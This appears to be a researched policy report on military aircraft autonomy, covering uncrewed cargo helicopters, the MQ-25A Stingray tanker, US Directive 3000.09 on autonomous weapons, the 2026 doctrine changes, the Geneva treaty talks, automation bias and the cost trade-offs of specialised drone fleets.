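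The Washington Times (2013) reported that the two helicopters delivered 3.2 million pounds of cargo on more than 1,000 missions in their first 16 months, or roughly 3,000 pounds a flight. They also let commanders send fewer convoys. Lockheed Martin (2014), which developed the uncrewed version with the helicopter's maker, Kaman, reported that they delivered more than 4.5 million pounds on thousands of missions during the full deployment of almost three years.

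One of the two crashed on 5 June 2013 while carrying rations to an outpost. Lamoth (2014), in *Why pilots couldn’t stop a Marine Corps drone helicopter from crashing*, explains that the team expected a 15-mile-an-hour headwind on the approach, but the helicopter met a tailwind. If the tailwind was just as strong, the helicopter's airspeed was 30 miles an hour lower than planned. That is a large difference for a helicopter slowing down to deliver, because rotors need more power to hold it up when less air flows through them.

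KPBS's *K-MAX Unmanned Helicopter Crashes In Afghanistan* (2013) reports a Marine spokesman's statement that the K-MAX was flying to a predetermined location without a pilot's input. Lamoth describes the remote operators trying to recover it. The accounts can both be right if software was flying the helicopter until the trouble started and the operators then intervened too late.

The helicopter was also carrying 2,000 pounds of supplies on a line, according to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 156603*. A load on a 15-metre line takes about eight seconds to swing out and back. If a remote operator notices the swing late and corrects it about four seconds (half a swing) after they should, the correction pushes the load further in the direction it is already moving. Onboard software can react sooner, but only if its designers planned for that wind and load.

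Nobody died, but the crash destroyed an $11.1 million aircraft. One crash in thousands of missions is a good record for an experimental aircraft in a war, though it is limited evidence because it comes from two helicopters flying many similar routes. The helicopter crashed on approach, which fits the view that arriving is the hardest part of a mission.

### Cargo trials since K-MAX

In 2012 and 2013, the US Army was testing Black Hawk helicopters that could fly themselves, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Unmanned Hellos*. In August 2025, a National Guard sergeant used a tablet to direct an optionally piloted Black Hawk during an exercise in Michigan. Letting a soldier direct the helicopter is a useful step because the troops who need the supplies usually know best where it can land.

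Small drones carry much less but are already used near the front. The Marine Corps' TRV-150, which has several rotors, can carry about 150 pounds for nine miles, enough for one heavy artillery shell or a day's food and water for perhaps ten people. Ukrainian units also deliver cargo using software that controls drones as a group, but an operator still flies the last and most difficult minutes by hand.

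Fixed-wing cargo aircraft have an easier job because they usually fly between runways. In the summer of 2025, a Cessna Caravan fitted with Joby Aviation's automation flew more than 7,000 miles around Hawaii during a US Air Force exercise, and staff in Guam supervised many of the flights. The exercise was a good test of long-distance supervision in the region where demand is greatest, but it provided little evidence about deliveries to places without a runway.

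### The MQ-25A Stingray

The MQ-25A Stingray is the US Navy's first drone designed to operate regularly from aircraft carriers. The Navy had planned a carrier drone for combat, but in 2016 it made refuelling the main job, according to the Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray* (2026). Surveillance is a secondary job. Some F/A-18 Super Hornet fighters now have to refuel the others, so each Stingray would free fighters for combat.

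The Navy wants a Stingray to deliver at least 14,000 pounds of fuel 500 nautical miles from the ship. If a fighter burns 12 pounds per nautical mile, that fuel would last about 1,170 miles. It would let two fighters each fly about 290 miles further out and still return, or four fighters about 145 miles each. A large strike would therefore need several tankers.

To refuel a fighter in flight, a tanker trails a hose with a basket on the end, and the fighter pilot steers a probe into the basket. The tanker holds a steady course while the pilot makes the most delicate movements, so flying the tanker is a sensible job to automate early. Automation will be harder when the aircraft taking the fuel is uncrewed too.

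Air vehicle pilots plan the MQ-25A's route from a control station on land or aboard the carrier. Once they give the command, the onboard software runs the engine, guidance and flight controls, according to Boeing's *First US Navy MQ-25A Stingray completes test flight* (2026). The pilots monitor the aircraft and can change the mission or abort it. Boeing describes them as "on the decision-making loop" and, like Anduril, applies the phrase to flying the aircraft.

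The first Navy Stingray flew for about two hours on 25 April 2026 from Boeing's site in Mascoutah, Illinois. According to Boeing, it taxied, took off and landed by itself after its pilots pressed a few buttons. The U.S. Navy's *MQ-25A Stingray achieves successful first flight, advancing future of naval aviation* (2026) describes the pilots as controlling the aircraft from the ground station, which sounds more hands-on, but they were probably choosing manoeuvres for the software to fly. According to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, pilots commanded the landing gear to retract until a four-hour flight on 6 October, when the aircraft first raised it automatically.

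Later that month, the Navy announced that the carrier USS Ronald Reagan, sailing in the Pacific, had controlled a Stingray by satellite from more than 2,100 miles away. Satam (2026), in *MQ-25A Stingray Remotely Controlled from USS Ronald Reagan*, writes that the drone took off for the test. But in its statement, reproduced in Seapower's *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station* (2026), the Navy says only that the drone was at Boeing's site. The test therefore shows that the ship's equipment can reach and command the drone, but may not show that the ship can manage a flight.

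In September 2026, before testing was finished, the Navy awarded Boeing the first production contract for the MQ-25A Stingray, worth $562 million. C4ISRNET's headline gives a slightly lower figure. The contract pays for three aircraft and early parts for three more, with deliveries starting in 2029, according to Seapower's *Navy Awards First Production Contract for MQ-25A Stingray* (2026).

The Stingray's schedule has slipped repeatedly. The Navy first planned to have the aircraft ready for operations by 2024 and now expects it in February 2029, according to Defense One's *Navy’s drone refueler notches first flight* (2026). The Congressional Research Service reports that flight tests will continue until the end of fiscal 2029, in September of that year. The Stingray could therefore enter service before its flight tests end, and the Navy would have to change aircraft it already has if testers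 found a serious fault late.

The Navy approved production of the MQ-25 in May 2026, a month after the first flight. The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, had recommended doing an assessment first that included flights from a carrier. Its report *MQ-25 Stingray Carrier Based Unmanned Aerial System (CBUAS)* found too little data to judge whether the aircraft would be effective, reliable enough for service or able to survive.

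The Stingray's best-known success came in June 2021, when a Boeing-owned prototype became the first uncrewed aircraft to refuel another aircraft, a Super Hornet, according to Aviation Today's *Boeing Demos MQ-25 MUM-T Capabilities Without Ground Control Comms* (2021). The test office notes that the prototype had a different fuel system and communications from the Navy's version, and used a different ground station. The flight showed that the idea works, but the Navy still has to show that its own aircraft can do it. The accounts of the April and October flights mention no transfer of fuel.

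By November 2026, Boeing and the Navy were preparing to send a Stingray to a carrier for the first time, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom*. Before that, trials in Maryland will cover the precision landing system and flying in carrier-controlled airspace, according to Boeing in Shephard's *US Navy’s MQ-25 Stingray approaches carrier-integration tests*. These trials matter more for daily use than another flight over Illinois, because a tanker has to fit in among jets landing close together, some of them low on fuel.

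A fighter pilot who needs fuel could contact the MQ-25 Stingray directly instead of going through the carrier. This would save time and could still work if the enemy jammed the satellite link. Boeing first tried direct control in a 2021 virtual test, in which the Stingray worked with crewed aircraft without a ground operator. In another simulator test, a Super Hornet pilot ordered the tanker to release its refuelling basket, according to Shephard's *Boeing tests new MQ-25 Stingray software for crewed-uncrewed teaming*.

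In 2026 Boeing tested newer software in flight during an Emerald Flag exercise in Florida. Two crewed propeller aircraft, a Beechcraft 1900D and a King Air E90, exchanged commands over Link 16, a widely used military data link. Satam reports that Boeing plans to put the software on the Stingray and the Super Hornet after further tests. The tests so far have shown that the messages arrive, but they have not involved a real Stingray and a real fighter together, or two pilots who want the tanker at the same time.

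### What people control when there is no weapon

US policy on autonomous weapons exempts unarmed aircraft, but people still have to make decisions about a cargo or tanker flight that affect who lives and who dies. The first concerns people on the ground. Planners can estimate the risk to them with a simple formula:

expected people hit = chance of a crash × area the wreckage covers × people per square kilometre

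If a crashed drone's wreckage covered 500 square metres, it would hit one person on average in a town with 2,000 people per square kilometre, and 0.005 on farmland with ten people per square kilometre. Even if a detour over the farmland doubled the flight time, and with it the chance of a crash, the expected harm would be a hundred times lower. But the detour might delay blood that a wounded soldier needs. The software can calculate both routes, but a commander has to decide how much risk to civilians is acceptable.

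In shared airspace, a drone can and should turn away from a light aircraft by itself, because there may be no time to ask a person. A person needs to decide whether the drone may fly there at all and whether to close the area to other aircraft. Closing it makes the drone's task much easier but may delay a rescue helicopter.

Somebody also has to set priorities among units. If two outposts request the only available drone, the software can compare distances and loads, but both outposts may mark their requests as urgent. The same problem arises with a tanker when one fighter is nearly out of fuel and four others need fuel to continue an attack. A rule could require the tanker to always refuel the aircraft in danger first, but it would have to allow for a pilot who reports an emergency too early and for a commander who knows that troops are waiting for the attack.

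Diverting a resupply drone to collect casualties is harder still. Suppose an uncrewed helicopter is carrying ammunition to one outpost when another requests it for a wounded soldier. The software can check the fuel, the balance and whether the landing site looks safe, but it cannot determine whether the first outpost can hold out without the ammunition. It should not decide whether the soldier is better off leaving now without a medic or waiting an hour for a crewed helicopter. A drone not designed to carry people may also be unsafe for a patient. Planners could let the drone prepare the diversion and request approval, and have it continue its original task if the link fails.

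### Whether cargo should come first

Militaries have good reason to introduce autonomy in cargo aircraft before armed ones. A wrong decision by an armed drone can kill someone immediately, while the K-MAX crash resulted in the loss of a helicopter and its load. Cargo flights also happen often and follow similar routes, so engineers can gain a lot of experience quickly. But some resupply and refuelling errors would be much more serious. Ammunition delivered to the wrong position could arm the enemy, and a tanker that fails to arrive could leave several crews without enough fuel to get home.

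The more serious objection is that slow cargo aircraft may not survive near an enemy. K-MAX flew where insurgents had few weapons that could reach it. The Reaper did well in similar conditions but suffered heavy losses in the war with Iran. A cargo helicopter is also slow, and has to fly low and stop where the enemy may be watching.

Combat losses would sharply raise the cost of delivering supplies. An $11.1 million helicopter that carries 3,000 pounds a flight and crashes once per 1,000 flights costs about $3.70 for each pound it delivers, before fuel and maintenance. If the enemy shot down 3 per cent of flights, the average helicopter would last about 33 flights and the cost would rise to $111 a pound. Commanders might pay that for blood or missiles, but they are unlikely to pay it for drinking water.

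Twenty small drones could spread the risk by carrying the same 3,000 pounds in 150-pound loads. At the same 3 per cent loss rate, the average amount delivered would not change, but if losses were independent, there would be almost no chance of nothing arriving. Because the drones have a short range, something larger still has to bring the supplies to within a few miles of the front.

The Stingray can stay further from the enemy, but it is far too expensive to lose regularly. The Pentagon puts the programme's cost at $255.8 million per aircraft, including development and construction. The 500-mile refuelling distance is measured from the carrier, so enemy fighters or long-range missiles may still be able to reach the aircraft there.

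Cargo flights between well-protected bases are the most sensible place to start using resupply drones, because they have runways, repeated routes and a low chance of attack. But years of successful flights in those conditions would provide little evidence about whether a drone could find a safe place to land in a dusty field under fire.

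## Rules on human control of force, applied to each role

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which sets US rules on autonomous weapons, covers armed escorts and swarms but not unarmed cargo drones, however autonomous they are. How much scrutiny an armed system gets depends mainly on whether a person or the software selects the targets. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. President Trump ordered another revision in June 2026, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it, so the 2023 text is still the safest guide.

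### Two kinds of weapon

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets by itself. This includes weapons with a human on the loop, meaning an operator who supervises the weapon and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, but its software can still find possible targets, rank the selected ones and time the shot.

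A particular flight of enemy aircraft or formation of tanks counts as a specific target group, but a type of target, such as one model of tank, does not. A pilot who orders an escort to attack "those four fighters" is therefore using it as a semi-autonomous weapon. If the pilot instead orders it to attack any fighter of that model north of a river, it is acting as an autonomous weapon.

### Human judgment and senior review

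Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", but the Congressional Research Service cites a US government paper from August 2018 that calls the term flexible, because the right level can differ between weapons, situations and even functions of one weapon. People can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without controlling it manually. A commander who studies an area and then sends a swarm to attack radars there might meet the standard without seeing any of the radars.

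Other requirements are more concrete. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for new input. Software changes made after the main operational tests need further testing. This could slow the overnight updates that Shield AI hopes for, at least when they affect the use of weapons.

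Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Pentagon's head of research joins them for the first and its head of acquisition for the second. They check the legal review, the risks to people and objects that are not targets, and whether engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon that does not work as intended. If the algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets later change substantially, the weapon needs a new review. A swarm approved to attack radars in a desert might need another review before attacking them in a city.

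The senior review comes fairly late. "Fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments, and in smaller programmes formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, so a company could build and fly a prototype swarm before any senior official had approved it. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, though a recent law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver.

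Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the directive's 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Outsiders cannot easily tell which weapons have passed a review. The Pentagon said it could not comment on the process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). However, the Pentagon must send Congress's defence committees a yearly report until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

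### The directive applied to each role

The table shows how the 2023 text would probably apply to typical tasks.

| Aircraft and task | Category | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed drone watching an area, carrying cargo or refuelling aircraft | Outside the directive | No |
| Armed surveillance drone attacking a vehicle its operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Escort firing at an aircraft its pilot selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
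| Escort jamming radars that it selects itself | Autonomous, but neither lethal nor kinetic | No |
| Swarm dividing up targets its operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Swarm attacking any mobile radar it finds in an area | Autonomous | Yes |

The directive leaves out unarmed aircraft, although what a surveillance drone reports can strongly influence an attack. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole kill chain, from finding a target to hitting it, as a weapon system. That would bring the drone's search software under the same testing rules as the aircraft that fires. It could also bring in satellites, maps and databases, making the category too broad to be useful. Covering only software that proposes particular targets would deal with most of the problem.

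An escort's classification depends largely on the exact order it receives. In the official statement on the Fury's missile test, General White said the jets could carry out the firing sequence "within pilot-defined parameters". If the parameters identify an aircraft the pilot has selected, the jet is semi-autonomous. If they describe a type of aircraft in a block of airspace, the jet is autonomous and probably needs senior review.

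Swarms raise a harder problem when a target group breaks up. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm at a particular tank formation scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. According to the article, it is uncertain whether the swarm may then search for them one by one.

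At 30 kilometres an hour, each tank could have travelled ten kilometres in 20 minutes, so the swarm would have to search more than 300 square kilometres. Unless another aircraft has tracked the tanks, the swarm can only look for vehicles of the same type, and a vehicle type does not count as a specific target group. The sensible reading is that the swarm should stop and ask the operator again, because the operator's selection no longer identifies which vehicles it may attack.

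### Whether an escort may defend aircraft without approval

The directive exempts some defensive weapons from senior review, but not from testing or legal review. Two of these exemptions could apply to an escort.

One exemption covers the defence of platforms with people aboard against urgent or overwhelming attacks. An escort that shot down a missile heading for an F-22 could qualify, because the text allows "networked" defence, so the weapon need not be on the F-22. The other exemption covers the defence of remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles on operations, which could include an escort protecting itself or another drone. It is not limited to local defence against urgent or overwhelming attacks. Read literally, it could give an escort more freedom to protect another drone than to protect a pilot, which may be unintended.

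Both exemptions require the target to be "materiel", which means equipment. A missile clearly qualifies. The US military's general definition of materiel includes aircraft, so an enemy fighter probably qualifies too, although shooting it down could kill its pilot. Both exemptions also require that an operator be able to stop the attack before it causes unacceptable damage. Nobody can do that once jamming has cut an escort's data link, which is when autonomous defence would be most useful.

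Neither exemption covers an escort that flies ahead to clear the sky of enemy fighters, because it is attacking, even if those fighters might later have threatened the formation. Other cases are less clear. If an enemy fighter 60 miles away turns towards the formation, lawyers might disagree about whether that is an attack in progress. The directive requires officials to document every decision that a weapon is exempt, but does not require them to publish the reasons.

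The text could therefore let a supervised escort shoot at incoming missiles, and perhaps at attacking aircraft, without senior review or a pilot's approval of each shot. The Air Force has made a stricter promise, that only a human operator can decide to release a CCA's weapon.

### Software that could fire but is not allowed to

An escort that fires when a pilot approves can already follow a target, get into position, prepare the missile and launch it. If it also finds and identifies targets, the pilot's approval may be just one message that the software waits for. Removing that requirement could take very little engineering, but removing it safely would take far more, because the software would have to recognise the attacks that a person would have refused.

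Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets by themselves. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each attack. By this account, the military uses a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one.

Such a drone could meet the directive's definitions of both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous weapon, because the first depends on what the weapon "can" do and the second on what it "is intended" to do. The directive partly solves this by requiring a review of any weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, apart from the exempt uses. It is less clear what happens if the software can select targets but nobody has declared that ability a mode.

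The strength of the restriction also depends on how it is enforced. A rule in a training manual is easy to ignore in an emergency, and a ground crew might be able to change a software setting. A stronger restriction would require, for each attack, a code that only the operator's equipment can generate.

Some restrictions exist because the software is not good enough. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon responded with coercive measures that the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls unprecedented.

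The June memorandum then ordered agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system on which American forces depend, or block its use. This is reasonable for a pilot in flight, who should not lose an autonomous wingman because of a contract dispute. But it also removes one check on how the military uses the software, so limits on that use depend more on rules that officials can change.

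Weapons that select their own targets have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect and attack radars since the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Russia's V2U can reportedly select and attack targets after losing contact with its operator. Some analysts called the Turkish Kargu-2 drone fully autonomous because of how government forces used it in Libya's civil war, but its manufacturer disputes this. Footage and wreckage reveal little about whether a person approved an attack, because the drone can look and fly the same either way.

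### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 the US military revised its doctrine on choosing targets without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* republished Bloomberg's report. The doctrine describes current systems as having a "human in the loop", where a human initiates actions. A new chapter describes future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and states that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

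The chapter does not authorise any such weapon, and the directive already allowed one to go ahead after a review. But officers use doctrine to plan and train, so those who expect AI to initiate actions are more likely to ask for aircraft that can do so. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide any.

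A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That statement is consistent with the doctrine if the official was describing current practice, but it leaves the Pentagon to decide which decisions are critical.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews. It told the Pentagon to adopt AI deliberately and respect the chain of command, but did not specify how much human judgment an attack should require. It defined "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, a definition that a weapon with a human on the loop could meet.

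The 90 days ended on 3 September. The law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, so Congress may see a new version before the public does.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules that would put much of the directive into law, as part of the annual defence policy bill. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a central record of failures and near misses, and could not let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

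The committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It relied on the Pentagon's independent test office to check that weapons work against realistic opponents. But the administration was asking Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, and detailed testing rules would be much less effective if the office lacked the staff to apply them.

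These rules are not law. The House passed its defence bill in July, but a vote to begin debate on the Senate's version failed, and committee staff were still negotiating a compromise by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Lawmakers were still asking for unrelated changes to the bill in early December, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. The bills expire if Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027. The rules could return soon afterwards, because they largely follow a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee.

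### British policy

In its 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", and said Britain had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons. It also accepted that people could exercise control by setting a weapon's operating limits beforehand.

UK policy is stricter than US policy because it rules out some weapons instead of sending them for review. But the UK's term "context-appropriate" is as flexible as the US term "appropriate", and UK policy might allow a swarm that selects radars within tight limits. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons that it could apply in practice, and the government declined.

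The policy may be changing. 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей* mentions a Financial Times report that Britain may allow AI to choose targets in war. This is weak evidence because the article mentions the report only in passing, and "choose" could mean anything from suggesting targets to an officer to attacking them.

### The Geneva talks

No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, but the existing law of war applies to them. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements for a future instrument without deciding whether it should be binding, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială*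 (2026).

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots campaign, had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The states instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

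The conference works by consensus, so a few states can block a proposal that most support. More than 100 states wanted a treaty, but Russia obstructed the talks and the United States opposed binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Ukraine was among the countries that supported or were willing to accept a protocol, even though it is developing autonomous weapons for its defence.

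Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The new mandate is a step forward because the group can now develop an instrument instead of only discussing what one might contain. But the veto remains, and air forces could field many more of these aircraft before the two years end.

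States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee's call for negotiations. A treaty without the United States and Russia could put pressure on them but would not bind them.

### Approving every attack

A person who approves each attack can judge the target at that moment. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Meeting these requirements can depend on details such as who is standing beside a vehicle. Approval also makes it easier to hold someone responsible, because a specific person decided on each attack.

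The main evidence against relying on approval concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to point out, while students without it missed 3 per cent. Those with the aid also followed its wrong advice when instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

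Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded in their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* that experts show the same bias as students and that training and instructions do not prevent it. They found that people are most likely to stop checking a machine when other tasks compete for their attention. A fighter pilot directing several drones works under those conditions.

Knowing more about AI may help people avoid trusting it too much. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or a machine. People who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, but this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the study is only a rough guide to how trained crews would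 behave.

In March 2003, during the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. A British inquiry found that the Patriot system had mistaken the jet for an incoming anti-radar missile and that its operators had about a minute to decide. They were in the loop but had little information with which to question the computer's classification. Automation bias was one cause, and the failure of the Tornado's identification signal was another.

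Approval can also become a formality. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target in Gaza. The Israeli military disputed this account and said that analysts checked each target independently. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, a point Prompt Media makes about such systems, but if Abraham's account is right, the human check added very little.

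Suppose software proposes 100 targets and ten are wrong. A careful reviewer who catches nine errors allows one wrong attack, while a hurried reviewer who catches three allows seven. Both are humans "in the loop," so the term is a poor measure of how much protection a reviewer provides.

Better software can make the human check weaker. If only one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, a person reviewing 40 a week will see a mistake about once every six months, and may have stopped looking for one by then. An air force could measure this by putting known false targets into training exercises and counting how many the crews reject. A crew that approved nearly all the false targets would need more time, better pictures or fewer aircraft to direct.

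Software and the person choosing a target could also catch each other's errors. NDTV reports that some experts want software to compare targets with public maps and flag anything odd. The Pentagon has been investigating a strike on a school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. A warning that a map showed a school there might prevent that kind of mistake.

Human approval is still useful because even a hurried person catches some mistakes and may have information the software lacks, such as a report that a friendly convoy has taken a wrong turn.

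### Whether approval is too slow

Sometimes a person clearly cannot decide in time, as when a missile closing at 2,000 knots from ten nautical miles away arrives in 18 seconds. But the directive already lets supervised weapons shoot at such missiles without separate approval for each shot.

The argument is weaker for attacks on other aircraft at long range. In the earlier example of two aircraft closing at 1,000 knots, the pilot had 108 seconds, enough for about three decisions. It is weaker still for most attacks on ground targets. A missile launcher may drive away while a pilot studies its picture, but in most cases the pilot would miss a chance to attack rather than lose the aircraft.

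With a swarm, the number of approval requests is a bigger problem than the speed of each decision. A commander could reduce the number by approving a particular group of vehicles as targets in a single decision, and the swarm would still count as semi-autonomous under the directive.

When jamming blocks the approval, faster decisions do not help. The commander must either let the aircraft attack within limits without it or accept that the aircraft will not attack.

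The targeting doctrine also cites rivals' progress in AI. An opponent who skips human approval could shoot first, and in air combat a few seconds can decide who survives. But the opponent's software would also make mistakes, including attacks on its own side, as the Patriot did. How often the opponent would gain an advantage depends on error rates that neither side is likely to publish.

### Setting limits beforehand

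A commander who sets limits before a mission has time that a pilot in combat lacks. Lawyers can check the plan, and analysts can look for villages and hospitals in the area. The limits also still apply when jamming blocks the data link. A swarm that may attack only warships, for one hour, in a stretch of open sea without civilian traffic could be safer than a system in which a tired person approves a target from pictures every 20 seconds.

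The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). This makes it hard to compare the military gain from an attack with the expected harm to civilians, because both may change after launch.

A reasonable test is whether the commander would have approved an attack on every object that the software might plausibly select within the limits. The warship example could pass. In the earlier example, software looking for missile launchers among thousands of ordinary vehicles raised mostly false alarms, so a swarm that attacked every flagged object would fail.

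Automation bias can affect this approach too. If planners accept a manufacturer's error rate without checking it, that mistake carries over to every attack in the mission.

Campaigners want a stronger standard, "meaningful human control", than the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that the US government prefers. Neither term has an agreed definition, as Just Security notes, but they can lead to different answers. A commander who launches a swarm within careful limits and then loses contact with it may already have exercised enough judgment to satisfy the US rule. Many supporters of meaningful human control would object that nobody can respond if civilians arrive.

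A judgment made at launch could be good enough for a radar in an empty desert, but it could be out of date within minutes on a road with civilian traffic, where the stricter standard makes more sense.

### Banning weapons that select people

The Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots want to ban autonomous weapons that target people. A radar gives off a signal that software can recognise, but nothing about a person's appearance reliably shows that they are a lawful target. A soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is protected, and a farmer carrying a tool may look like a fighter with a rifle. The UN human rights office also fears that armed groups and criminals could obtain such weapons.

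A ban would be simpler than measuring how much control a person has. The convention's members set a precedent in 1995 when they agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used them widely.

The ban would mainly prevent a swarm from searching for soldiers. It would not affect surveillance, cargo or tanker drones, and escorts are meant to attack aircraft and missiles. This is a good argument for the ban, because states could give up a particularly dangerous use while keeping most of the aircraft they are buying.

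However, a ban on targeting people would not protect everyone inside the objects that software selects as targets. A swarm built to attack military lorries could mistake a bus for one and kill dozens of civilians. Campaigners therefore also want restrictions on other autonomous weapons.

The US government has argued that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. If software ever became better than frightened soldiers at recognising civilians, a ban might lead to more deaths. But accuracy against tanks or ships would not show that software had reached that point, because identifying a vehicle is very different from judging whether a person is fighting, surrendering or passing by.

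Any ban would also be hard to verify. An inspector could not tell from an aircraft's cameras and missiles whether its software was set to select people as targets. The Senate committee's proposed records of target selection could help American investigators find out after an attack, but Russia or China would have little reason to believe records they could not check.

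## War-game and cost evidence on specialised aircraft

For the same money, an air force can buy many simple aircraft that each do one job, or fewer aircraft that each do several. Players in war games on collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) have favoured a mix, with cheap, simple aircraft leading the attack. But the games mainly show what experienced people chose to use, and nobody has measured which fleet would win. The cost of each option is easier to work out, though it depends heavily on how many aircraft the enemy shoots down.

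### The case for each kind of fleet

A specialist aircraft is cheaper because it leaves out equipment its job does not require. Gunzinger, Stutzriem and Sweetman (2024), in *The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare*, argue that not every CCA needs its own radar, jammer and long-range radio if the aircraft in a group share information automatically.

A CCA designed for one mission will also do it better than one designed for balanced performance. Travis Sharp of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, makes this point in *No Dominant Strategy for Air Dominance* (2025). An aircraft that fires its missiles and goes straight home can be fairly simple, but one that stays near the enemy to watch or jam needs better stealth from every direction, sensors that do not transmit, and more electrical power.

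Software savings are less certain. An aircraft with one job has fewer behaviours to test, but some players in a 2023 war game noted that checking the code is the largest cost. Engineers can then copy the software cheaply across a fleet.

Suppose a basic aircraft with two missiles costs $10 million, a radar adds $6 million and a jammer adds $4 million. For $80 million, an air force could buy four aircraft that each carry both a radar and a jammer. Or it could buy six, of which two carry a radar, two carry a jammer and two carry neither. The six specialised aircraft would carry 12 missiles instead of eight and give the enemy more targets.

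The specialist group is easier to cripple, however. If each aircraft has an independent 20 per cent chance of loss, the chance that at least one radar and one jammer survive is:

Six specialists: (1 − 0.2²)² = about 92 per cent

Four multi-role aircraft: 1 − 0.2⁴ = about 99.8 per cent

The gap widens if the enemy can identify the two aircraft with radars, because shooting them down would leave the group with no radar. Jamming the links between the aircraft would also leave four of the six specialists without radar information, whereas every multi-role aircraft has its own radar.

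Multi-role fleets also need fewer spare parts. Suppose an air force has three types of aircraft, and each type needs an average of four new fuel pumps a week. If failures are random, it must stock eight pumps for each type, or 24 in all, to have at least a 95 per cent chance of meeting that type's demand for the week. A single type with the same total demand would need only 18.

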